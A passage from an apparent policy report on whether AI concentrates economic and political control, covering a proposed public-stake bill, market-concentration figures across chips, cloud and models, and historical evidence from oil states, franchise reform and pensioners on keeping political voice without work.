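In Germany, the worker in the earlier example who objects to software that watches her could turn to her works council, which employees elect. An employer generally needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff, and a conciliation panel settles disputes. This gives workers a real say in how their employer uses AI, but it depends on the company having employees to elect the council.

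Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly at random so that they resemble the population, and the members hear from experts before they vote. A company would find it hard to court the members years in advance, since nobody knows who they will be. In 2016, Ireland set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which recommended changing the constitution to allow abortion. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

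AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. Anthropic trained an experimental model on those principles but was not obliged to use them in its products. To act as a check, an assembly would need the legal power to delay or reject a decision and the right to see the information behind it. Assemblies take months, so they are probably better suited to setting rules, such as when an employer may let software dismiss people, than to approving each new model.

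### Slower innovation

The American Action Forum argues that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive people of new products. The Sanders bill also has an abrupt threshold. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would keep all its shares, while one with $201 million would give up half. Investors would pay less for a company they expected to cross the threshold, and some companies might try to stay just below it.

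Narechania and Sitaraman answer the general objection by arguing that concentrated markets slow innovation too. Investors may avoid a startup if its cloud supplier could copy the product, and they report that several companies have accused Amazon's cloud business of such copying. They also argue that online businesses grew partly because rules kept internet providers from favouring their own services. This is a good argument for interoperability and equal access, which make it easier for newcomers to enter the market, but a much weaker one for taking half the stock of a company that has just become successful.

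Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Under the bill, though, if an AI company moved its headquarters overseas through a merger, the US would generally still tax it as American if its old shareholders kept more than half the stock. A founder could still avoid this rule by starting the company abroad, and the bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country.

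Narechania and Sitaraman also argue against waiting to regulate AI until it stops changing so quickly, because by the time regulators understand a technology well, the companies that own it may be powerful enough to block new rules. Waiting would be especially risky if automation weakened the public's leverage in the meantime.

### What the courts might allow

Price regulation has a long legal history in the United States. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois limit what grain warehouses charged because so many people depended on them. Later decisions added that a regulated company must be able to earn a fair return. Non-discrimination duties are legally more doubtful where they affect speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court indicated that the First Amendment can protect a social network's choices about which posts to show. A duty to rent computing power to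 any customer would be much easier to defend in court than a duty to rank everyone's posts neutrally.

The Sanders bill is more vulnerable. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and shareholders would surely argue that the bill takes half their company. Taxes don't usually count as takings, and the bill calls the transfer an excise, a tax on an activity. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation, but that tax was 1% of income and didn't give the government shareholder votes. If judges decided that the bill taxed property itself, Congress might have to divide the tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for companies concentrated in a few states.

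The commission could also lose its independence. Under the bill, the president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way. If the Court struck down the protection and left the rest of the law in place, the president could control half the votes in every large American AI company. This risk is a strong example for people who think the government would be the more dangerous owner.

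### After the midterm elections

When Sanders introduced the bill, Republicans controlled Congress and Roll Call called it unlikely to become law. Democrats then won both chambers in November 2026, but President Trump vowed to veto their legislation, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so someone would have to introduce it again.

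In *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*, Sanders also urged Democrats to halt the building of AI data centres, pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He plans to reintroduce a bill for the pause and the ban next year, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, which cites the news site Axios. In a speech declaring AI a national emergency, covered in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, he cited polling in which 81% of Americans thought Congress wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. That suggests wide support for rules of some kind, but it doesn't show whether people want public ownership.

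Giving the public a share of the money has broader support than giving it control. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Dario Amodei has suggested taxes that could pay for a basic income or an investment account for everyone, and Trump has talked about giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes more generally, and Wilkins and Tucker think critics overlook the civic benefits of these stakes.

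Trump doesn't seem to be waiting for Congress. CBS News reported that he was considering a government stake in Nvidia, though he had expressed concern about legal problems such as insider trading. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the administration had acquired its existing stakes without congressional approval, and compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. The public could own part of the AI industry before Congress has decided who should vote the public's shares, or for what purpose.

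## Evidence on whether control is concentrating

The case for public rules or public ownership is stronger if control of the AI industry is becoming more concentrated. Whether it is depends on the layer of the industry. A few companies dominate chipmaking, but many sell AI models, and some of the most important ties between companies don't show up in market shares.

### How economists measure concentration

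The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

A market with only one firm would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in this example. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

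If the two largest firms in the example merged, the index would rise to 5,400. If the largest instead bought only 9% of the second largest, the index would stay at 3,000, although the buyer would receive 9 cents of every dollar of its rival's profit and have less reason to undercut it. The index would also stay at 3,000 if all four firms rented their computers from one supplier. A high score doesn't prove that customers are worse off, since a firm may have won its share by being better. The index also doesn't directly measure how much customers depend on these firms.

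Akimitsu calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, mostly from 2025 and 2026 figures, and graded each figure by how directly it was observed. Official counts get the best grade, and stand-ins, such as cloud revenue in place of computing capacity, get the worst. Where a source lumps small firms together, the calculation omits their squared shares, so the true index could be somewhat higher.

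The table combines some of these results with newer figures. Where only the largest firms' shares are available, the index is a minimum.

| Layer | Shares | Index | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML 100% | 10,000 | No change |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC 90% (2025) | 8,100 | Unclear |
| AI chips | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4% (April–June 2026) | 4,550 | Probably down |
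| Ownership of AI computing power | Five US companies 71% (end of 2025) | 1,150 to 1,700 | Up |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% (July–September 2026) | 1,293 | Down |
| Model usage on one platform | Largest provider 19% (July 2026) | 1,149 | Unclear |
| Business spending on models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% (2025) | 2,770 | New leader |
| Smartphone operating systems | Android 72%, iOS 28% (2025) | 5,970 | Little change |

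### Chips and the companies behind them

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Akimitsu points out that American antitrust officials can't do much about either company or about China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal needed for chips. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Geology doesn't explain most of this concentration. For example, China processes 93% of the world's graphite but has only 32% of the reserves. Other countries could build their own refineries, but that would take years.

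Nvidia has supplied between 70% and 90% of AI chips during the boom, but its share has slipped over the past year or so, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026). The lower figure in the table is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, which Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) reported. The estimate measures computing power shipped and includes the chips Google makes for itself, so it isn't directly comparable with counts of chips that companies sell to each other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also gives wide error ranges, most spanning roughly a factor of two.

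AI developers' purchasing plans may be a better sign of change. Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with the leading developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to a JPMorgan report covered in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. One developer told JPMorgan that it could now get a model running on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD in three days, down from six to 12 months a year earlier, because newer AI models do much of the engineering. If other developers have the same experience, automation is removing a barrier to switching that protected Nvidia for years.

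Google has started selling its chips outside its own cloud (The Straits Times, *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*, 2026). However, demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so some of Google's customers may be buying its chips only because they can't get enough of Nvidia's. AMD, Google and Nvidia also all depend on TSMC to make their chips, so switching between them wouldn't help a buyer if TSMC's factories stopped.

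The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that local companies supplied about 41% of China's AI accelerators in 2025 and Nvidia supplied 55%. The local companies' share makes the world market less concentrated, but it doesn't help an American buyer who can't or won't use Chinese chips.

### Who owns the computers

Cloud computing looks fairly competitive. The combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports figures that put it back at 61% a year later. The sum of the squares of the three companies' shares, a measure of concentration, fell from 1,410 to 1,293. Newer providers such as CoreWeave took some of the business, and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company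 xAI, won 3% of the market in its first year selling cloud services.

Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% even though its market share fell by three percentage points, because the whole market grew 55%. AI makes up only about a third of this market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so the shares could be quite different for AI alone. The figures also count Anthropic as a newcomer competing with Amazon and Google, with a 2% share, because it sells access to its models as a cloud service. But it runs those models largely on computers it rents from those two companies.

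Ownership of AI computing power, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Google alone had about 25%. The index would probably still be below 1,800, though that depends on how evenly the other four companies divide the rest of the five's share. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer looking for a supplier, but less so for one that wants a supplier with no competing model, since four of the five develop large models themselves.

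No AI developer had an overwhelming lead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The error ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the computing power they used.

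### Who sells the models, and who reaches the users

The low index for model usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of its activity in July 2026. But OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so their choices are a poor guide to those of a bank that has built its systems around one model. Akimitsu treats the figure as a proxy for the same market but cautions that it is a snapshot of a single platform.

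Spending gives a different result. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone put the index at about 2,770, well into the highly concentrated range. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimate needs checking against company accounts, but Google doesn't publish its revenue from its models. Menlo's estimates also show that a leader can lose share quickly, since OpenAI had 50% in 2023.

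Phones are one of the most concentrated routes to users. Google's Android and Apple's iOS run almost all the world's smartphones, according to web-traffic counts by the analytics firm StatCounter. App distribution is somewhat less concentrated, because Android phones in China mostly use app stores not run by Google. But it can be more concentrated for an individual, since most iPhone owners can install apps only through Apple's store. Some governments have begun to change this.

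### Signs that power is spreading

The lead among AI models changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The intervals between changes have since become much shorter. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models work out unfamiliar games, ARC Prize Foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 63% in early September. On the broader index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Astra tied with another of Anthropic's models on 7 September. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was five points ahead.

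The technical lead has mostly passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is good evidence that no company has locked in the lead, but weaker evidence that newcomers can take it.

Open-weight models give people an alternative to all three. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best ones trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. They were still some way behind in September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. A gap in points is hard to convert into months, and it matters more for some work than others. The 66% on OpenRouter suggests many developers find such models good enough.

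Most of the companies still publishing new open-weight models are now Chinese, and some Chinese companies use American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to NDTV Profit, a bill that has passed the US House of Representatives would restrict this use of chips. If it became law and worked, open-weight models might fall further behind, and American customers would have a worse alternative to American companies.

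Prices are falling too. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But Anthropic also says it preserved its profit margins. In the first half of 2026 it kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Customers have gained mainly because the models became cheaper to run. Competition may well have pushed Anthropic to pass on some of the savings, but it hasn't reduced Anthropic's margin.

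That margin has to pay for research and training, so it isn't all profit. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), although its second quarter was profitable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's binding contracts for computing power with customers who can leave at any time.

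This evidence supports the International Center for Law & Economics' doubts about an AI monopoly, at least for models. It is less informative about the companies that Anthropic has to pay whether or not its customers stay.

### Signs that control is tightening

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. Google's parent company and Amazon later raised their planned spending. Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, so they don't include any of this spending. The big companies' share could rise further, unless their smaller rivals are growing faster.

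They are also investing in the developers that rent from them. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). It has invested about $18 billion and may add up to $15 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the same $33 billion total but divides it differently. Google has committed up to $40 billion. As explained earlier, these partners have almost no votes, so Amazon can't simply tell Anthropic what to do.

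Amazon has stronger leverage as a seller of Anthropic's models. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and terms, and that they could favour their own models. If one of them did, Anthropic could try to sell to those customers directly, but it would be asking them to leave a supplier that already holds their data.

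Cloud providers also depend on Anthropic, because a provider without Claude would lose customers to one that had it. Anthropic also uses chips from four makers and rents computing capacity from several companies, including SpaceX. A smaller developer with one supplier and a less popular model would be in a much worse position.

Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, backs some of the newer cloud companies. Over the last three quarters, it spent 58% of its operating cash flow on acquisitions and stakes in other companies, according to the JPMorgan report. JPMorgan thinks a change in how Nvidia finances its customers could affect CoreWeave and other young cloud companies. These companies are making the cloud market less concentrated, so part of that improvement may depend on Nvidia's financing.

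Two purchases in 2026 extended control from one layer to another. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. Nvidia promised to keep the site open, and developers could move their models to another site if it didn't. But Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, would be able to decide which models visitors see first and whose chips the models run on most easily.

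SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI. Cursor had let its users choose between several companies' models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI's decision was understandable, since it would otherwise be supplying a competitor, but users still stood to lose a choice because of a deal between companies in different markets. The purchase would not change the concentration index for chips or for models.

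### Models that most people can't use

Market shares also leave out models that a company doesn't sell, or sells only to a few customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations before the wider public. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities in that area. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model in September with restricted access. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that, according to The Next Web, came from an unreleased model.

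OpenAI has good reason to limit who can buy Astra's hacking abilities. It rates them at the highest level of risk in its own safety policy, and selling them to everyone would put a lot of people in danger. But limiting access also lets OpenAI choose who can defend themselves with the best tools. The gap between what a developer has and what its customers can buy is hard for outsiders to measure, and it may matter more than the gap between one public model and the next.

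### Whether a short lead could become a lasting one

A lead of a few months could still grow if, as 80,000 Hours describes, better models speed up the research behind their successors. Suppose two companies would each make one unit of progress a month without AI's help, and one is 3 units ahead. The leader's models make its research 50% faster, while the follower's weaker models speed its research up by 30%. After a year, the leader has made 18 units of progress and the follower 15.6, so the lead has grown from 3 to 5.4 units.

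Now suppose the follower can rent the leader's model, so that both work 50% faster. The lead stays at 3 units, but the follower can cover that distance in two months instead of three. Faster research therefore helps the leader most when it keeps its best model to itself. This is one reason restricted access could matter for competition even when the original motive is safety.

How much the models actually help is uncertain. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. As a rough guide, if the 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster:

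1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time and researchers have to wait for computers to run experiments. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with work that it doesn't lead.

In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

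Outside evidence is more modest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose at about 16 points a year. That is hardly a sudden acceleration, though progress might have slowed without the help of AI.

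The present evidence doesn't show one company increasing its lead over the others. In September, Dario Amodei wrote that AI had started to improve itself "across the industry". If he is right, several companies are getting the same kind of help from AI, and the leader's advantage depends on how much better its private models are than its rivals'.

### Figures that would settle the question

Epoch AI's next ownership figures should show whether the 2026 spending pushed the five largest owners' share of computing power well above 71%. Data on how much each owner uses itself, how much it rents out, and to whom would be even more useful. A rising share would be less worrying if independent developers could get the same computing power from several unrelated owners.

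For models, the best evidence would be how much customers spend on each developer, including sales through the clouds, and how many switch after a price rise or a change in terms. A concentration index of 2,770 isn't very alarming if a quarter of customers can leave within a month, while an index of 1,149 could still be a concern if almost none leave or if they all end up renting from the same owner.

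How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models would need to be measured in months, on the kinds of work people depend on. If the lag grew from a few months to more than a year, and the same developer stayed in front through several generations of models, it would be hard to argue that competition still gave people a good alternative to switch to.

The most important numbers for judging whether a company's lead will last are how far its private models are ahead of the ones it sells, and how much faster its researchers work with the private models. Only the developers have these numbers. A company could let independent evaluators run the same research projects with its private model, its public model and a competitor's. Rivals would have a good chance of catching up if the private model saved a few days on a month's work, but probably not if it saved three weeks.

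## Evidence on whether people keep a political voice when their work is not needed

Even a company with a lasting lead in AI would have to obey the law, and voters could ask their government to restrain it. According to the intelligence-curse argument, governments would stop listening, because rulers look after people only while they need them. No economy has yet run without workers, so the evidence comes from partial cases, including governments funded by oil, the people who won the vote in the 19th century, and pensioners, who have kept a lot of influence after leaving work.

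### Governments that live on oil

Oil can fund a government while employing few of its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such governments are less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He related each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10 (most democratic), to its fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier, adjusting for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. He estimated that oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a state as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995.

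Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops didn't. This fits the idea that rulers respond to people whose work they need, since farming employs many more people for each dollar of exports. But the money from crops goes mostly to private owners, while governments collect much of the money from oil and mines. The comparison can't show which difference matters.

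Ross found some support for the idea that untaxed citizens demand less from their government. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but that accounted for only about 6% of the effect, leaving most of it unexplained.

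A country's history might explain both its oil dependence and its lack of democracy. For instance, a badly run state may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to fit the theory, while 19 became more democratic as their resource income grew. Ross had acknowledged in a footnote that his own result lost its statistical significance when he made this kind of comparison.

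*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until around 1970. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table gives the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year.

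| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | $100 or more | Under $500 | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, an undemocratic country with little oil had a 56% chance of becoming democratic in those 22 years, compared with 29% for one that produced at least $100 of oil per person. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

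This is probably the best reading of the evidence, though Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove the seizures caused the change. The effect is also modest, since they estimate that oil income explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy within authoritarian oil producers after 1984. Oil money seems to help dictators survive, but a lot of other things matter more.

The finding counts against government ownership of AI companies, because it suggests that the risk to democracy grows when the state takes the money. Before the 1970s, most oil profits went to private firms, as most of the money from AI does now, and oil did no measurable harm to democracy in that period.

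But private ownership of the oil did cause harm. After Iran nationalised a British company's oil in 1951, the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister responsible. Most of the oil companies were also foreign to the countries where they drilled, while the largest AI companies are based in the democracy whose rules matter most to them. They can lobby its legislators and spend money on its elections, and comparisons of oil states can't be used to measure how much influence that gives them.

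### Extra money for Brazilian towns

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of money. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, found a cleaner test in Brazil, where the federal government gives towns money according to their population. The amount jumps at certain thresholds, so a town with 10,200 people is due noticeably more than an otherwise similar town with 10,150. The federal government also audits the accounts of towns chosen by lottery, which provides a measure of corruption that doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions.

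The study covered the mayors' terms from 2001 to 2008 in towns with fewer than about 51,000 people. When a town received 10% more money:

- The chance that auditors found corruption rose by 4.7 percentage points, and for serious violations by 7.3 points.
- The share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree fell by 2.7 points.
- The mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain this by arguing that voters can see the quality of the roads and schools but not how much the mayor has stolen. A mayor who steals 5 from a budget of 50 cuts services by 10%, which makes him look incompetent. Stealing 5 from a budget of 100 cuts services by only 5%. Larger budgets therefore let mayors steal more without losing votes, and this attracts worse candidates. The data support this explanation, since voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds.

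The voters in these towns had free elections throughout and still lost some control over their mayors, so the vote may not be enough by itself. But this outcome is much milder than the intelligence curse. Local taxes supplied only 6% of these towns' revenue, so the mayors hardly needed residents as taxpayers, yet the mayors still had to provide services to win elections. Earlier research on the same programme, which Brollo and colleagues cite, found that larger transfers in the 1980s led to more spending on schools and higher literacy.

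The result applies fairly directly to a government that collects large sums from AI companies, and suggests that it should publish independent audits of what it does with the money. It applies less well to the companies, because users can't vote out a chief executive over what an audit reveals, as voters can with a mayor who steals too much.

### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway is the usual example of a country that got rich from oil without neglecting its citizens. Norwegian men had won the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than half a century before drillers found the first big offshore field in 1969. When the money arrived, voters could already dismiss a government that wasted it. Parliament set up a fund to save much of the revenue, and since 2001 governments have generally aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected real return.

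Democracy may survive sudden wealth if it is established before the wealth arrives. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada both stayed democratic through resource booms in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil helps authoritarian governments survive but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies.

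These countries were also comparatively rich, which makes it hard to credit their institutions alone. Ross estimated that finding oil worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. His calculation depends on income and does not separately account for old institutions. Venezuela is a mixed case because it became a lasting democracy in 1958, decades after its oil industry began, but lost that democracy this century.

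Norway also still needs its people. Most government revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on what people earn and buy, and Norwegians staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not of what would happen if the state no longer needed workers.

Norway's most useful lesson for AI companies is that it is easier to agree on who may spend a fortune before anyone has it. A company's trustees or public overseers would have a better chance of controlling it if they got their powers while the company still needed outside money and permission to build.

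### How working people won the vote

In Britain, reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884 gave many more people the vote, and heavier taxes on the rich followed. Those in power must have expected something like this. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they gave way because they feared revolution. They could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed. The vote made future payments credible because the poor could then set taxes themselves.

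A simplified version of their model shows when each offer works. Suppose that the rich can afford to transfer T a year to the poor, and that a successful revolt would be worth R a year. The poor are well enough organised to revolt in a fraction q of years, and the rich pay only in those years. If we ignore the first payment and treat all later years alike, transfers prevent a revolt when:

qT > R

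The vote gives the poor T every year, so it prevents a revolt when T > R. Suppose T is 10 and R is 6. If the poor can threaten a revolt in four years out of five, transfers are worth an average of 8 a year, and the poor will settle for them. If they can threaten a revolt in only one year out of five, transfers are worth an average of 2, and only the vote will satisfy them.

People whose leverage is about to disappear should ask for power instead of money, and they may be in a better position to get it than people who can make trouble every year. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this difference explains why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead of extending political power. Their model simplifies greatly, and they posted a correction in 2018, so its exact conditions matter less than the point about promises.

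In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen used European reforms between 1820 and 1938 to test the theory that governments extend the vote because they fear revolution. They measured the threat by revolutions in nearby countries, which could frighten a government without being a result of its own policies. Unrest at home is a poor measure because governments may reform early to prevent it. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions nearby, which strongly supports the theory. But a revolution abroad can also spread ideas about equality, and this test can't fully separate the effect of those ideas from the effect of fear.

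Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations: the elite's values changed, rival factions within the elite wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform to strengthen its own position. They accept that all three probably played a part. Britain's 1867 reform fits more than one explanation. Crowds had torn down the railings of Hyde Park the year before, but the Conservatives were also trying to outdo the Liberals, and passed a broader reform than the one they had just helped defeat.

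Women's suffrage is the hardest case for the theory that governments extend the vote because they fear revolution, since few governments expected women to start one. It also fits poorly with the theory that people gain the vote through their work. The British reform of 1918, often described as a reward for women's work in the First World War, excluded women under 30, including many of the munitions workers. People have sometimes gained a political voice without the power to force anyone to grant it.

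In this theory, the poor win the vote because they could revolt and seize the country's wealth. Unlike a strike, this threat does not depend on the rich needing them as workers. Strikes did sometimes matter, as in Belgium, where a general strike in 1893 helped win the vote for all men. But if revolt was usually more important, automated policing and weapons would threaten people's political voice more than losing their jobs would. Automation that made the rich richer would also give everyone else more to gain from a revolt.

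The theory is less useful for judging whether people would keep the vote once they could no longer threaten anyone. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, reasoning that parties and voters would make this difficult, but automation might make it easier.

The part about promises applies well to companies. A company that offers free services or a share of its profits while it fears regulation could stop once the fear has gone. Seats on its board or a legal right to a share would last longer. The part about revolt doesn't apply directly, because people who want to take over a company's wealth have to act through a government, so they have only as much leverage over the company as they have over the state.

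### Pensioners

Pensioners are the best evidence against the claim that political influence depends on work. Most do no paid work and live partly on money the government collects from other people, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. When President Reagan proposed large cuts in benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing the cuts.

Votes explain a lot of this. According to the US Census Bureau, about three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. Children also do little paid work but can't vote, and their poverty rate has fallen less than older people's. By the bureau's official measure, poverty fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in 2023 among older Americans, and from 27% to about 15% among children. Changes in family life and parents' wages also affected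 children, so the vote can't explain the whole difference, but it very likely contributed.

Wealth is a weaker explanation. Older Americans own a large share of the country's property and stocks, and some can use that wealth to fund campaigns. But the political scientist Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that poorer pensioners, who depend most on Social Security, the public pension, were especially active in defending it. She argues that the programme itself helped turn older people into committed voters by giving them an income worth defending and the free time to do so.

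This seriously challenges the idea that people on a basic income would keep it only by permission. If almost everyone received one, its recipients would be the largest group of voters in the country, and cutting it could end a politician's career.

But pensioners do depend on other people's work. Younger workers pay most of the taxes behind Social Security, and many accept this because they expect to retire themselves and would otherwise have to support their parents. In 1996, Congress ended the guarantee of federal cash assistance for poor families with children, although the parents could vote. These parents were a smaller group than pensioners, voted less, and had fewer allies, and most taxpayers didn't expect to join them. People who lost their jobs to automation could be in a similar position while they were a minority, and might gain influence as their numbers grew.

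Votes also protect pensioners less when the government depends on someone else for money. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because its foreign creditors demanded savings, even though pensioners were a large part of the electorate. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might likewise give in to their demands. Pensioners have no comparable power over the companies, except through pension funds that own shares, and a controlling founder can outvote those funds.

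### What has happened to jobs so far

Most people still do plenty of work that they could withhold, but workers' share of income has fallen. The decline began long before companies could use AI to write reports or software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That measure isn't directly comparable with the 58.4% for 2019 given earlier. A falling share can also reflect higher profits in industries that have automated very little, so the decline doesn't show that AI is replacing people.

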